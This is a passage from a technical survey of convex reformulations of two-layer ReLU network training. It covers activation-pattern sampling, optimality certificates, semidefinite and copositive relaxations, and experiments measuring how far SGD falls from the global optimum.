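| Patterns in use | J | J − p* (two or more neurons) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| active at x = −1 | 2.375 | 1.125 |
| active at x = 1 | 1.375 | 0.125 |
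| both | 1.25 | 0 |

Wang and colleagues connect the theorem to SGD through an earlier result that the limit points of SGD on neural networks are stationary in this sense. The solution from a converged run is therefore the best possible for its patterns, and a better optimiser could improve on it only by finding different patterns. Ergen and Pilanci compare gradient descent to an active-set solver, which works with a small subset of the variables. In gradient descent, the subset changes whenever a neuron's pattern changes.

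The theorem doesn't quantify how much including the missing patterns would lower the objective. The network's own patterns cannot be used to measure this, because a certificate restricted to them always gives a gap of zero. The theorem also applies to limit points, whereas real runs stop after finitely many steps.

### Data that need only two patterns

For some data sets, the necessary patterns are so few that a gradient-trained network can easily contain them all. A classification data set is orthogonally separable if examples of the same class never have a negative inner product and examples of different classes never have a positive one. For such data, *Polynomial-Time Solutions for ReLU Network Training* shows that the dual constraint reduces to two simple conditions, one for each class, and that two neurons are enough for an optimal network.

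The reason also explains why gradient training can succeed. Let r be the negative gradient of the loss with respect to the predictions, as in the earlier certificate for general losses. With the hinge or logistic loss, each entry of r is zero or has the same sign as its label. A neuron with a positive output weight can therefore gain only from positive examples. Its largest gain is the length of Σ rᵢxᵢ over the positive class, since adding vectors with non-negative inner products never shortens a sum. A neuron pointing in the direction of this sum is inactive on every negative example. The same argument works for the negative class, so M is the larger of the two lengths.

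Suppose a stationary network with weight decay has a neuron with a positive output weight that is active on exactly the positive class, and a neuron with a negative output weight that is active on exactly the negative class. By the stationarity condition, both lengths equal β. So M = β, and the network is globally optimal.

In *The Convex Geometry of Backpropagation*, Wang and Pilanci (2021) study the corresponding question without weight decay. They consider gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the step size goes to zero, and give a condition on the dual variables under which its limit points solve a convex program. The condition holds for orthogonally separable data. The training objective has no regulariser, so the one in the convex program comes from gradient flow's implicit bias toward small weights.

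The worked example is not orthogonally separable, because both targets are positive and the two inputs have a negative inner product. Changing the second target to −1 would make it orthogonally separable, but a network whose hidden weights are all positive would still be stuck, because no neuron is active at x = −1. Even for orthogonally separable data, a guarantee therefore requires initial hidden weights of both signs.

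### How many patterns to sample

A solver can sample a pattern by drawing a random Gaussian vector g and recording which examples satisfy xᵢᵀg ≥ 0. Ergen and Pilanci bound the number of draws needed to find every pattern. Let θ be the probability of the rarest one. A given pattern escapes N draws with probability at most (1 − θ)^N ≤ e^(−θN), so all P patterns appear with probability at least 1 − ε if

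N ≥ (1/θ) log(P/ε).

For the three points (2, 2), (3, 3) and (1, 0), the two rarest patterns each correspond to an angle of 45 degrees, so θ = 1/8. With P = 4 and ε = 0.05, the bound is 36 draws. (Ergen and Pilanci's own examples measure angles in radians instead of as a share of the full circle, which makes the bound about six times too small. Six draws would then seem sufficient here, but they miss at least one pattern more than 70% of the time.)

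Since θ cannot exceed 1/P, this bound is always larger than the number of patterns. Random sampling is simpler than listing the patterns systematically, but it does not avoid the computation that so many patterns require.

A solver does not need every pattern, however, because some optimal solution uses at most n + 1 of them. Bai, Gautam and Sojoudi (2023) exploit this in *Efficient Global Optimization of Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, with a guarantee about whether one more random pattern would lower the program's value. Suppose the solver has drawn N patterns and draws another. The program on all N + 1 patterns has an optimal solution that uses at most n + 1 of them, and removing any other pattern leaves the value unchanged. The draws are interchangeable, so the newest pattern is one of those in use with probability at most

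(n + 1)/(N + 1).

With 300 examples and 3,009 sampled patterns, this is 10%. But a small probability of improvement does not imply a small distance from p*, because the neuron that matters most may lie in a cone so narrow that random draws almost never hit it.

Ergen and Pilanci also reduce the number of patterns directly. They list only the patterns of X̂, the best approximation of X with rank k, and then train on the original data. If σ is the (k + 1)-th largest singular value of X, the resulting ReLU network satisfies

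J ≤ (1 + Lσ/β)² p*,

where the Lipschitz constant L limits how fast the loss can change. Squared loss has no such constant, but the unsquared distance ‖f(X) − y‖ has L = 1.

This guarantee is strong only if σ is well below β. With σ = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the factor is 1.21. In an experiment by Ergen and Pilanci with ten examples, β was 0.1 and the discarded singular values were all 1, so the guaranteed factor was 121, though the actual values were closer to p* than that. For 300 Gaussian examples in ten dimensions, the smallest singular value is about 14, so leaving out even one dimension gives a factor of about 20,000.

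### The √log n guarantee

As Kim and Pilanci (2024), in *Convex Relaxations of ReLU Neural Networks Approximate Global Optima in Polynomial Time*, point out, the relative error of Bai and co-authors' method is unclear. Their own theorem bounds it for random data. They assume that the entries of X are independent standard Gaussian numbers, that the ratio c = n/d is fixed and at least 1, and that d is large enough. Write p̃ for the value of the program on m/2 random patterns, with m at least as large as both m* and 320(√c + 1)² log(n/δ). Then, with high probability,

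p* ≤ p̃ ≤ C√(log 2n) · p*.

A standard solver finds p̃ in time proportional to d³m³, which is polynomial in both the dimension and n. Solving for p̃ approximates the optimum without listing exponentially many patterns.

Kim and Pilanci call the sampled program a relaxation, which can mislead because a relaxation normally gives a lower bound, while p̃ is an upper bound on p*. Their proof also uses a true relaxation, which drops the cone constraints. Without them, each neuron has a fixed on-off pattern that does not depend on its weights, as in a gated ReLU network. We write q and q̃ for the values without cone constraints.

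| | All patterns | Sampled patterns |
|---|---|---|
| With cone constraints | p* | p̃ ≥ p* |
| Without cone constraints | q ≤ p* | q̃, between q and p̃ |

Dropping both the constraints and some of the patterns gives q̃, which on its own is neither an upper nor a lower bound on p*.

The proof first finds a lower bound on q from the dual problem. Without cones, the dual constraint is ‖XᵀDᵢv‖ ≤ β for every pattern. If σ now stands for the largest singular value of X, then v = βy/(σ‖y‖) is feasible, because switching examples off cannot lengthen y. Substituting it into the dual objective gives

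p* ≥ q ≥ β‖y‖/σ − β²/(2σ²).

This lower bound is itself a certificate that holds for any data and any width. Computing it requires only one singular value instead of a search over patterns. In the worked example it gives p* ≥ 0.73, while the true value is 1.25.

The next step is to bound q̃ from above. With enough random patterns, the sampled linear models can fit the targets exactly using weight vectors whose total length is at most √2‖y‖/√λ, where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the average of DXXᵀD over random patterns. An exact fit has zero loss, so q̃ is at most √2β‖y‖/√λ. Apart from a small correction, both bounds are proportional to β‖y‖, and their ratio depends only on X. For Gaussian data, λ is at least d/10 and σ is at most about √(2d)(√c + 1), so for fixed c, q̃ is at most a constant times q.

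This result requires the norms in the penalty to be unsquared. Kim and Pilanci show that with squared norms, the optimum keeps falling in proportion to 1/N as the number N of sampled patterns grows, so the optimum of a sampled program could not stay within a fixed factor of the full program's.

The last step restores the cone constraints by writing each unconstrained vector w as a difference a − b of two vectors inside the cone for its pattern. The predictions don't change, because DX(a − b) = DXw, but the penalty rises from β‖w‖ to β(‖a‖ + ‖b‖). The increase is larger for narrower cones. In the plane, if w is at right angles to the middle of a cone with opening angle φ, the penalty grows by a factor of 1/sin(φ/2), which is 2.6 at 45 degrees. For Gaussian data and random patterns, Kim and Pilanci show that the factor is at most 2 + 200c√(c log 2n) with high probability, which is the source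 of the √(log 2n) in the theorem.

### How strong the guarantee is

The logarithm itself is harmless, since √(log 2n) is only about 2.5 for 300 examples. The main theorem leaves C unspecified, but the detailed version in the appendix gives the whole factor:

2√20 (√c + 1)(2 + 200c√(c log 2n)).

Kim and Pilanci's experiment has n = 300 and d = 10, so c = 30 and the factor is about 4.8 million. Even with as many dimensions as examples, the factor is about 9,000.

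In many cases, a network with all its weights at zero, whose objective value is ½‖y‖², does better than this guarantee. Suppose the 300 targets have a typical size of 1 and β is 0.1. For a Gaussian matrix of this size, σ is about 20.5, so the simple dual bound above gives p* ≥ 0.085. The zero network has J = 150, which is within a factor of about 1,800 of the optimum. At these sizes, the theorem guarantees less for the sampled program than we can prove for the zero network. The theorem is useful for showing how the bound grows with n. Its constants may be so large because the proof uses an exact fit and never uses the sampled program's ability to trade a worse fit for smaller weights.

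The required width is also large. With δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 117,000 neurons for the 300 examples, while n + 1 = 301 are always enough for a zero duality gap. The required width falls below n only when n exceeds about 16,000 for c = 1, or about 200,000 for c = 30.

In the experiment, about 30 sampled patterns, out of roughly 10¹⁷ possible ones, were enough to get a good objective value, and adding more made little difference. This suggests that the theorem is very pessimistic. But all the plotted values are upper bounds on p*, so the curve could have leveled off either because it converged to p* or because a useful pattern was too rare to appear in the sample.

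### The same bound for gradient methods

Kim and Pilanci combine their theorem with the stationary-point theorem to get a result for gradient training. They assume that fewer than half of the neurons' starting patterns change before training converges, and that the ones that change are a random selection. The final network is the optimum of the program on its own patterns, and at least m/2 of these are still the random patterns from the start. Removing the other patterns cannot lower the optimal value, and the sampled-program theorem bounds the optimal value on the random patterns. The final J is therefore at most C√(log 2n) · p*, with the same constant C as before.

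The argument covers SGD, Adam and any other method that ends at a stationary point from a random start. It doesn't analyse the training steps, so its conclusion depends on the assumption about patterns. Kim and Pilanci checked this assumption for gradient descent with squared loss, on random data and on the handwritten digits of MNIST, and found that it held. They also cite a lemma of Li and Liang that SGD with cross-entropy loss preserves most patterns for a limited time.

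A neuron's activation pattern changes whenever the neuron switches on or off for a single example, so the assumption is hard to satisfy with thousands of examples. It describes a network whose neurons' weight vectors barely change direction during training. The random selection is also doubtful, because the neurons that change most are presumably those whose changes reduce the loss most.

Weight decay also drives some neurons to zero, and the stationary-point theorem does not count their patterns. In the worked example with two neurons, each neuron has hidden and output weights of equal size. One is active at x = 1 with a positive output weight. The other is active at x = −1 with a negative output weight, so it pushes that prediction in the wrong direction, and training shrinks it towards zero. Both neurons keep their starting patterns at every step, but the run converges to 1.375, while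 the program on those two patterns has the value 1.25. This small case does not contradict the theorem about large Gaussian data sets, but it shows that the proof needs at least half of the neurons both to keep their patterns and to stay away from zero.

### A relative bound for a particular stationary point

A bound that uses the residuals of the trained network can be much tighter than one that covers all random starts. *Scaling Convex Neural Networks with Burer–Monteiro Factorization* (Sahiner et al., 2024) derives such a bound. The Burer–Monteiro method replaces a large matrix in a convex problem with the product of two thin matrices, which makes the problem smaller but non-convex. In the convex program for a network, the factors act as hidden and output weights, and the penalty on them is weight decay.

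In the notation used here, the bound follows from the convexity of the loss. Let f be the predictions at a stationary point and R the total penalty there. Let f* be the predictions of an optimal network with total size t* = Σⱼ‖uⱼ‖|αⱼ|. Convexity gives

½‖y − f*‖² ≥ ½‖r‖² − rᵀ(f* − f).

At a stationary point rᵀf = R, and by the definition of M, rᵀf* is at most Mt*. Adding the optimal network's penalty βt* to both sides gives

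p* ≥ J − (M − β)t*.

The optimal network's loss is not negative, so βt* is at most p*. If M is at least β, it follows that

(J − p*)/p* ≤ M/β − 1.

If M is at most β, the stationary point is globally optimal. For the stuck network in the worked example, M = 1 and β = 0.5, so the bound allows a relative gap of up to 100%, though the true gap is 10%.

For squared loss, the earlier certificate from scaled residuals gives a better bound with the same M. When M is above β, the relative bound guarantees only that p* is at least (β/M)J, and the dual value of the scaled residuals is never below that. In the example, the relative bound gives 0.69 and the scaled residuals give 0.84. The relative bound is still useful because the same argument works for any non-negative convex loss that is differentiable in the predictions.

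The amount of computation needed to find M depends on the problem. For a gated ReLU network with a sampled set of patterns, M is the largest value of ‖XᵀDᵢr‖ over the sample, which takes one matrix product per pattern. With several outputs, r becomes a matrix, and the largest singular value of XᵀDᵢr replaces the norm. The result bounds the distance from q̃, not from the optimum of the ReLU network.

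For the ReLU network itself, M again requires a search over all patterns, unless an upper bound is good enough. One such bound is σ‖r‖, with σ the largest singular value of X as before. Any stationary network therefore satisfies

J ≤ max(1, σ‖r‖/β) · p*.

Computing this factor requires no search and no assumptions about the data. For the stuck network, the factor is 3.2, while the true ratio is 1.1.

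## Lower bounds computed by semidefinite programming

One singular value of the data matrix is enough to compute a lower bound on p*, but the bound can be far too low. The exact dual gives a better bound but requires a search over activation patterns, which is impossible for most high-dimensional data. Semidefinite programming, a branch of convex optimisation in which the unknown is a symmetric matrix, is a compromise between the two. Prakhya, Birdal and Yurtsever (2024), in *Convex Formulations for Training Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, use it to bound the optimum in polynomial time without listing the activation patterns.

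### Lifting products of weights into a matrix

Lifting means treating each product of unknowns as a new unknown. The earlier example with one neuron and one training example (x = 1, y = 2, β = 1) shows how this helps. Let h⁺ = (u)₊ be the neuron's output and h⁻ = (−u)₊ the part that the ReLU cuts off, so that u = h⁺ − h⁻ and h⁺h⁻ = 0. The objective depends only on the three products F = h⁺α, A = u² and B = α²:

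J = ½(F − 2)² + ½(A + B).

This is convex in F, A and B, but the remaining difficulty is that the three numbers must come from actual weights. This requirement implies that F² is at most AB, because h⁺ is never larger than |u|, and therefore that |F| is at most ½(A + B). If we keep only this consequence, J is at least ½(F − 2)² + |F|. The minimum of that expression is 1.5, at F = 1, so the lower bound equals p*.

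For a general two-layer network, Prakhya and colleagues stack everything about neuron j in one vector λⱼ: its outputs h⁺ on the n examples, the cut-off parts h⁻, its hidden weights and its output weights. They then form the matrix

Λ = Σⱼ λⱼλⱼᵀ.

With d inputs and K outputs, Λ has 2n + d + K rows, however many neurons the network has. One block of Λ contains the predictions, and the penalty is a sum of diagonal entries, so the objective is convex in Λ. Two quantities, both linear in Λ, must be zero: the sum of all products h⁺h⁻, and the sum of squared differences between Xu and h⁺ − h⁻. The only remaining source of non-convexity is the condition that the 2n-row block containing the pairwise products of the entries of h⁺ and h⁻ must be completely positive.

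### Three cones of matrices

Complete positivity is easiest to understand alongside two related properties. We can compare them using a 2 × 2 matrix with ones on the diagonal and a number s in the other two entries.

| Cone | Definition | Values of s |
|---|---|---|
| Completely positive | sums of wwᵀ in which w has no negative entries | 0 to 1 |
| Positive semidefinite | sums of wwᵀ for any w | −1 to 1 |
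| Copositive | wᵀMw ≥ 0 for every w with no negative entries | −1 and above |

The matrix with s = −½ is positive semidefinite but not completely positive, because products of non-negative numbers cannot be negative. The matrix with s = 2 is copositive but not positive semidefinite, because w = (1, −1) gives wᵀMw = −2. The copositive and completely positive cones are dual to each other, and authors use "copositive program" for problems over either cone.

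The completely positive form of the training problem is exact because Λ can be split back into neurons. If Λ satisfies the complete positivity condition, it is a sum of terms λλᵀ in which h⁺ and h⁻ have no negative entries. The two quantities that must be zero are then sums of non-negative contributions, so every contribution is zero, and each term therefore corresponds to a real ReLU neuron.

Prakhya and colleagues prove that the number of terms need not exceed the larger of 2n + d + K and 2n² + n − 1. For 25 examples with two inputs and five outputs, the critical width is therefore at most 1,274 neurons. This limit is loose because the proof preserves every entry of Λ, while the objective depends only on the predictions and the penalty. *Vector-output ReLU Neural Network Problems are Copositive Programs* (Sahiner, Ergen and colleagues, 2020) also proves the earlier limit of nK + 1, which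 is only 126 neurons here.

The exact program is convex but NP-hard. A convex solver needs an efficient test of whether a matrix is in the feasible set, and no such test is known for large completely positive matrices.

### Relaxing the hard condition

Prakhya and colleagues replace complete positivity with two conditions that are easy to check. The matrix Λ must be positive semidefinite, and the block of h⁺ and h⁻ products must have no negative entries. Every network still satisfies these conditions, so the minimum under them is a lower bound on p* for any width.

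For matrices up to 4 × 4, the relaxed conditions are equivalent to complete positivity. The block has 2n rows for n training examples, so the bound is exact for one or two examples. In the earlier worked example with targets 2 and 1 and β = 0.5, the bound is 1.25. The certified gap of the stuck network is 0.125, which equals its true suboptimality, whereas scaled residuals gave a gap of 0.53.

The relaxation can be loose with three or more examples. Λ may then contain terms in which some entries of h⁺ are negative, as long as positive products from other terms outweigh the negative products. No ReLU neuron has negative outputs, so such a Λ may have a lower objective value than any network.

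The semidefinite bound is never worse than the singular-value bound of Kim and Pilanci, β‖y‖/σ − β²/(2σ²), where σ is the largest singular value of X. As in the one-neuron example, the length of the prediction vector under the relaxed conditions is at most σ/2 times the sum of squared weights, and minimising the objective under this limit alone gives the singular-value bound. The semidefinite bound is therefore exact when β is at least σ‖y‖, where the zero network is optimal.

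For smaller β, no theorem limits how loose the bound can be. Bartan and Pilanci explain in *Neural Spectrahedra and Semidefinite Lifts* that Max-Cut, the graph problem behind one of the hardness results for training, has a similar relaxation with a proven approximation ratio of 0.878 under certain restrictions. Prakhya and colleagues prove no such ratio for ReLU training and instead measure the bound's tightness by experiment.

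### Comparison with SGD

The experiments used two kinds of synthetic data. The first consisted of 100 random data sets of 25 examples, where each example had two Gaussian inputs and five outputs computed by a random network with 100 hidden neurons. The second was a spiral of 60 points in the plane, divided into three classes, with a target of 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others.

Prakhya and colleagues trained networks of 5 to 300 neurons with small step sizes until convergence, which took 500,000 iterations on the random data and 8,000 on the spiral. They ran SGD from five starting points for each configuration and kept the best result. They used the dual value from an interior-point solver as the lower bound, which is safer than using its primal value.

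Their objective is the squared loss without the factor ½, plus γ/2 times the sum of squared weights. It equals 2J with β = γ/2, so the percentages below also apply to J. The last column is the certified gap divided by the lower bound.

| Data | γ | SGD, 300 neurons | Lower bound | Certified gap | SGD's excess over the optimum, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random (averages) | 0.1 | 8.090 | 7.275 | 0.815 | 11.2% |
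| Random (averages) | 0.01 | 0.936 | 0.755 | 0.181 | 24.0% |
| Spiral | 0.1 | 16.593 | 16.235 | 0.358 | 2.2% |
| Spiral | 0.01 | 15.159 | 11.658 | 3.501 | 30.0% |

The spiral result at γ = 0.1 is a strong certificate because no two-layer ReLU network of any width can improve on SGD's value by more than 0.358. For comparison, the zero network has a value of 60 on this data. Even with five neurons, SGD reached 16.64, at most 2.5% above the optimum for any width.

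These figures are for the best of five runs. A single run could be worse, and the published values do not show how much the runs varied.

### Where the gap comes from

A certified gap in this experiment can arise because SGD missed the optimum for its width, the network is too narrow, or the relaxation is loose. The networks with 200 and 300 neurons were wide enough, because the critical width is at most nK + 1, which is 126 for the random data and 181 for the spiral. SGD's values also stayed the same, to two decimals, from 100 to 300 neurons at γ = 0.01 on both kinds of data. Prakhya and colleagues mention width as a possible cause because 300 neurons is below their own, larger limit on the critical width.

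For narrow networks, the gap between SGD and the lower bound may be due to the limited width. On the random data at γ = 0.01, SGD reached an average objective of 11.78 with five neurons and 1.32 with ten, while the lower bound, which holds for every width, was about 0.76.

For the wide networks, the relaxation is the more likely cause of the gap. Sahiner and colleagues solved a similar random problem and the spiral problem with an exact method and found that SGD, given enough neurons, reached almost the same value. If SGD was also optimal in Prakhya and colleagues' experiment, the whole gap of 3.501 on the spiral problem comes from the relaxation, and its bound is 23% too low.

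The gap, as a percentage of the lower bound, is smaller at γ = 0.1 than at γ = 0.01 on both kinds of data. Prakhya and colleagues expected this because stronger regularisation tends to smooth the objective and reduce the effect of non-convexity. It is also consistent with the bound becoming exact for large β. The bound is therefore least informative when weight decay is weak.

### Problem sizes and running times

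The computation needed to solve the relaxation doesn't depend on the network's width, but it grows quickly with the number of examples, n. Λ has about 4n² entries, and the number of constraints also grows with n². With a standard interior-point solver, doubling n makes each iteration take about 64 times as much computation. Prakhya and colleagues ran their experiments on a 28-core server with 192 GB of memory.

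| Data set | Training examples | Inputs | Entries in Λ | Time, γ = 0.1 | Time, γ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 25 | 2 | 3,249 | 11 seconds | 15 seconds |
| Spiral | 60 | 2 | 15,625 | 26 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Iris | 75 | 4 | 24,649 | 39 seconds | 3 minutes |
| Ionosphere | 175 | 34 | 148,996 | 1.2 hours | 2.3 hours |
| Pima Indians | 383 | 8 | 602,176 | 3.4 hours | 3.8 hours |
| Bank Notes | 685 | 4 | 1,893,376 | 29 hours | 28 hours |
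| MNIST, reduced | 1,000 | 20 | 4,120,900 | 18 hours | 43 hours |

The Iris problem took less time than the smaller spiral problem, probably because Prakhya and colleagues switched solvers. They used an interior-point method or a faster, less accurate first-order method, depending on the problem size. For all 60,000 MNIST training images at full resolution, Λ would have about 15 billion entries, and a single copy would take up about 117 GB.

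The semidefinite relaxation is more useful for Ionosphere, a set of radar measurements, than for the two synthetic problems. The synthetic inputs lie in the plane, so 60 examples allow at most 120 activation patterns, and the exact dual is easy to handle. Ionosphere's 175 examples in 34 dimensions allow up to about 10³⁶ patterns, yet the relaxation took only an hour or two.

Prakhya and colleagues did not compare SGD's objective with the bound on the real data sets, because SGD has difficulty approximating the global optimum there. That is a good reason if the aim is to measure how tight the relaxation is, but those data sets are the most interesting cases for measuring SGD's suboptimality. A small gap would have shown that SGD came close to the global optimum.

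On the real data, they instead used a heuristic without convergence guarantees to convert each solution of the relaxation into a network with 300 neurons, and measured its test accuracy. At γ = 0.1, these networks correctly classified 92.0% of the Ionosphere test examples, compared with 89.1% for SGD, but only 86.0% of the bank notes, compared with 98.8% for SGD. The training objective of the converted networks would have been more useful for judging suboptimality, because it gives a second upper bound on p*.

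### A smaller matrix for each activation pattern

The copositive program of Sahiner and colleagues for networks with several outputs lifts only the hidden weights. Once these are fixed, finding the output weights is a ridge regression, a least-squares problem with a squared penalty, and its solution has a closed form. Substituting that solution leaves an objective that depends only on products of hidden weights. For each activation pattern Dᵢ, let Uᵢ be the sum of uuᵀ/(2β) over the neurons with that pattern. The training problem becomes

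p* = min ½ tr(Yᵀ(I + 2Σᵢ DᵢXUᵢXᵀDᵢ)⁻¹Y) + β² Σᵢ tr(Uᵢ),

where Y holds the targets and tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. In the one-neuron example this is 2/(1 + 2U) + U, which has its minimum of 1.5 at U = ½.

Each Uᵢ must be a sum of products uuᵀ whose vectors u have pattern Dᵢ. Enforcing this condition is again NP-hard in general. The relaxation requires only that Uᵢ be positive semidefinite and that the matrix (2Dᵢ − I)XUᵢXᵀ(2Dᵢ − I) have no negative entries, so its optimal value is a lower bound on p*.

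This relaxation is exact for inputs with two dimensions but is not guaranteed to be exact for inputs with three, although Sahiner and colleagues state that it is exact for up to four. One counterexample uses five inputs of the form (1, cos θ, sin θ) at equally spaced angles. The identity matrix satisfies the relaxed conditions for the pattern with all five active, but it is not a sum of products from neurons with that pattern.

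This bound can currently be computed for low-dimensional data. Each matrix has only d rows, but the program needs one matrix for every pattern, and leaving out a pattern can raise the value above p*. Prakhya and colleagues ran this relaxation on the spiral data at γ = 0.01 and obtained 15.853 in about five seconds. SGD found a network with a value of 15.159, which a true lower bound cannot exceed. The run therefore cannot have solved the full relaxation accurately, perhaps because it used only some of the patterns.

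### Polynomial activations

Replacing the ReLU with a polynomial of degree two, at² + bt + c, removes the activation patterns altogether. The network's output is then

f(x) = a·xᵀ(Σⱼ αⱼuⱼuⱼᵀ)x + b·xᵀ(Σⱼ αⱼuⱼ) + c·Σⱼ αⱼ,

which is linear in the three sums. Bartan and Pilanci fix the length of every hidden weight vector at one and penalise β Σⱼ|αⱼ|. They prove that training is then equivalent to a semidefinite program with two matrices of d + 1 rows, one for positive and one for negative output weights. The program is exact for networks with at least 2(d + 1) neurons, and sometimes for narrower ones.

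The relaxation is tight here because finding M, the hard step in certifying a ReLU network, becomes easy. It requires maximising one quadratic function over a sphere, a non-convex problem that can be solved exactly and efficiently. For the square activation t², M is the largest absolute eigenvalue of Σᵢ rᵢxᵢxᵢᵀ, where the rᵢ are the residuals. A certificate from scaled residuals therefore requires one eigenvalue computation.

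This tractability depends on the penalty. With the square activation, scaling all the weights by a common factor multiplies the output by the cube of that factor but the weight decay term only by its square, the same mismatch as in three-layer networks. Bartan and Pilanci prove that training with weight decay is NP-hard at any width as β approaches zero. Penalizing the cubes of the norms instead makes the program exact again.

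One experiment compared SGD with the exact optimum on 100 random examples with ten inputs, using the square activation, an almost zero penalty (β = 10⁻⁶) and targets from a network with ten neurons. Some SGD runs stopped at local minima above the optimum, even with the best learning rate from a grid search.

The bound is therefore both exact and computable today, but only for polynomial networks. Bartan and Pilanci approximate the ReLU by 0.09t² + 0.5t + 0.47 for t between −5 and 5. The program's optimal value for this polynomial is not a lower bound for ReLU training, since the approximation can raise or lower the optimum.

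### Deep linear and quantised networks

Deep linear networks with squared loss and no weight decay also have a completely positive form, which Prakhya and Yurtsever (2026) derive in *Exact Convex Reformulations of Linear Neural Networks via Completely Positive Lifting*. The layers of such a network multiply to a single matrix whose rank is at most the width of the narrowest layer. Prakhya and Yurtsever express this rank limit through a second matrix and then lift both matrices.

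The size of the program depends only on the number of inputs and outputs, not on the depth or the number of examples. Even so, for 784 inputs and ten outputs, the lifted matrix has about 1.9 million rows.

The program gives no new computable bound. Reduced-rank regression already finds this problem's global optimum with a singular value decomposition, so we can calculate SGD's exact suboptimality without one. Prakhya and Yurtsever describe the value of their result as structural and suggest that relaxations might become useful for linear networks with constraints or regularisation.

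Quantised networks restrict each weight to a short list of values. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Provable and Scalable Training of Quantized Neural Networks with Ising Optimization*, give an exact completely positive form for training such networks at any depth and width. They encode the weights as bits, calculate limits on every neuron's input, and use additional bits to record which linear piece of the activation function applies to each example. Products of a bit and a bounded number can be written exactly as linear inequalities, so training becomes a quadratic problem with binary variables. They then use a known theorem to convert this problem into a completely positive program with the same optimal value.

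Li and colleagues stress that this moves the hardness elsewhere without removing it. For computation, they propose a series of lower bounds in which each training example has its own copy of the weight bits. The copies must agree on the averages of single bits and of products of up to k bits. At k = 2, the bound is at least as good as a standard semidefinite relaxation. The bound becomes exact when k equals the total number of weight bits, but the number of averages is then exponential in that total.

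Computing even the bound for k = 2 requires repeated searches over all bit settings of a subproblem. Li and colleagues run these searches on an Ising machine, optical hardware that tends to settle into low-energy bit settings. They also give certified intervals for the subproblems, which depend on a known limit on the machine's search error. Without such a limit, the supposed lower bound may be too high, just as a certificate for a ReLU network fails when the search underestimates M.

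Certified bounds are therefore realistic today only where an exact solver can replace the machine. The main experiments report accuracies and losses instead, including 94.95% accuracy in distinguishing coats from sandals in Fashion-MNIST images. That network's weights take up only 22 bits (2.75 bytes), so a computer could find the global optimum by trying all of the roughly four million possible settings.

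## Experiments comparing SGD with convex training

Researchers can measure SGD's suboptimality directly with an exact convex solver, but only on small or specially structured problems. On larger problems, they compare SGD with a sampled version of the convex program, whose optimal value is only an upper bound on the global optimum. Pilanci co-authored all the main comparisons, so they come from the group that developed the convex program.

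### Problems with a known optimum

Pilanci and Ergen began with five points on a line, x = −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, with targets 1, −1, 1, 1 and −1. They used squared loss, gave each neuron a bias and ran SGD ten times at each of three widths: 8, 15 and 50 neurons. The exact convex program has only 40 unknowns (10 activation patterns × 2 output signs × 2 coordinates). With 8 neurons, SGD got stuck above the optimum, and more of the ten runs reached it as the width grew.

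Five neurons are enough for a zero duality gap on five examples, so a network with 8 neurons could have reached the global optimum. A shortage of neurons therefore does not explain why some runs missed it.

Missing patterns are a more likely explanation. If the starting weights point in random directions, a neuron has about a 5% chance of starting with each of the four rarest patterns, and it also needs the right output sign. For any one of these patterns, the chance that no neuron starts with both the pattern and the right sign is 81% with 8 neurons, 68% with 15 and 27% with 50. Neurons can change pattern during training, so a network can still recover from a bad start, but a wide network depends less on such changes.

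The second problem had 50 points in the plane, each labeled +1 or −1. Pilanci and Ergen used hinge loss, 50 neurons and batches of 25 examples. Most of the ten SGD runs ended slightly above the optimum. The table gives their published values for both problems and for a linear convolutional network.

| Problem | SGD's objective | Optimum | SGD's time | Solver's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five points on a line | 0.001 | 0.001 | 421 s | 1.2 s |
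| 50 points in the plane | 0.0032 | 0.0026 | 890 s | 118 s |
| Linear convolutional network, 387 images | 0.804 | 0.803 | 65 s | 1.4 s |

The tie in the first row is weak evidence because the two values agree only to one significant digit. Values of 0.0014 and 0.0006 would look the same after rounding.

In the second row, SGD is about 23% above the optimum. Fifty neurons are enough for 50 examples, so the width is again not the cause. The gap is small compared with the total possible reduction. A network with all its weights at zero has a hinge loss of 1 per example, and SGD achieved at least 99.9% of the possible reduction from that starting value. The excess probably consists mostly of weights that are larger than necessary.

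With a constant learning rate, the randomness of small batches keeps the objective slightly above the minimum that SGD is circling. A smaller learning rate would remove some of SGD's excess over the global optimum, so the excess does not prove that SGD was stuck. Pilanci and Ergen do not give their learning rates or describe a search for good ones.

They also made the planar problem harder by placing a negative example close to the positive ones. All ten SGD runs then ended well above the exact optimum and above the value of a sampled program. This is their clearest case of SGD failing, because a gap that large is harder to attribute to noise.

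SGD did much better on the linear convolutional network. Pilanci and Ergen trained 30 filters on 387 CIFAR-10 images, in batches of 60. All five runs came within about 0.1% of the optimum, and their filters were almost identical to those of the convex solution. When the filters wrap around the edges of the input, a Fourier transform turns each convolution into a multiplication, and training reduces to a lasso with one coefficient per frequency. The network has no ReLU and therefore no activation patterns for SGD to miss, so it lacks the main obstacle in the other two problems.

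### Networks with several outputs

Sahiner and colleagues looked for a case in which SGD has trouble finding the optimum. They drew 25 random two-dimensional inputs and used a random network of 100 neurons to compute five targets for each. They trained networks of 10 and 50 neurons, five times each, with squared loss and β = 0.01. None of the 10-neuron runs reached the optimum, but the 50-neuron runs came very close.

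Sahiner and colleagues tuned the learning rate more carefully here, starting with the highest rate that did not make training diverge and halving it whenever the loss stopped improving. Their "SGD" used all 25 examples at every step, so it was gradient descent with momentum and had no batch noise.

SGD may have failed to reach the reference value with 10 neurons simply because the network was too narrow. The reference value is the optimum for arbitrarily wide networks, and even the best 10-neuron network may be above it. The general limit on the critical width is 126 neurons for this problem. The 50-neuron runs show that 50 are nearly enough for this data set, but no one calculated the optimum for 10.

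The reference value came from the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, with the network's total size fixed at t. The algorithm's search for the best neuron is hard when the network has several outputs, but 25 examples in the plane allow only 50 activation patterns, so an exact search is possible. Each step required 50 searches, for a total of 1.5 million over 30,000 steps.

Sahiner and colleagues did not know the right value of t in advance, so they started from the size of the SGD solution and adjusted t by hand to 1.495. A wrong t gives a value above the optimum, as does stopping the algorithm early, so their reference value is an upper bound on the optimum. They could have checked it with a certificate, since M is easy to find for such small data.

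This near-tie suggests that the relaxation accounts for most of the certified gap of up to 24% that Prakhya and colleagues found for wide networks on similar random data.

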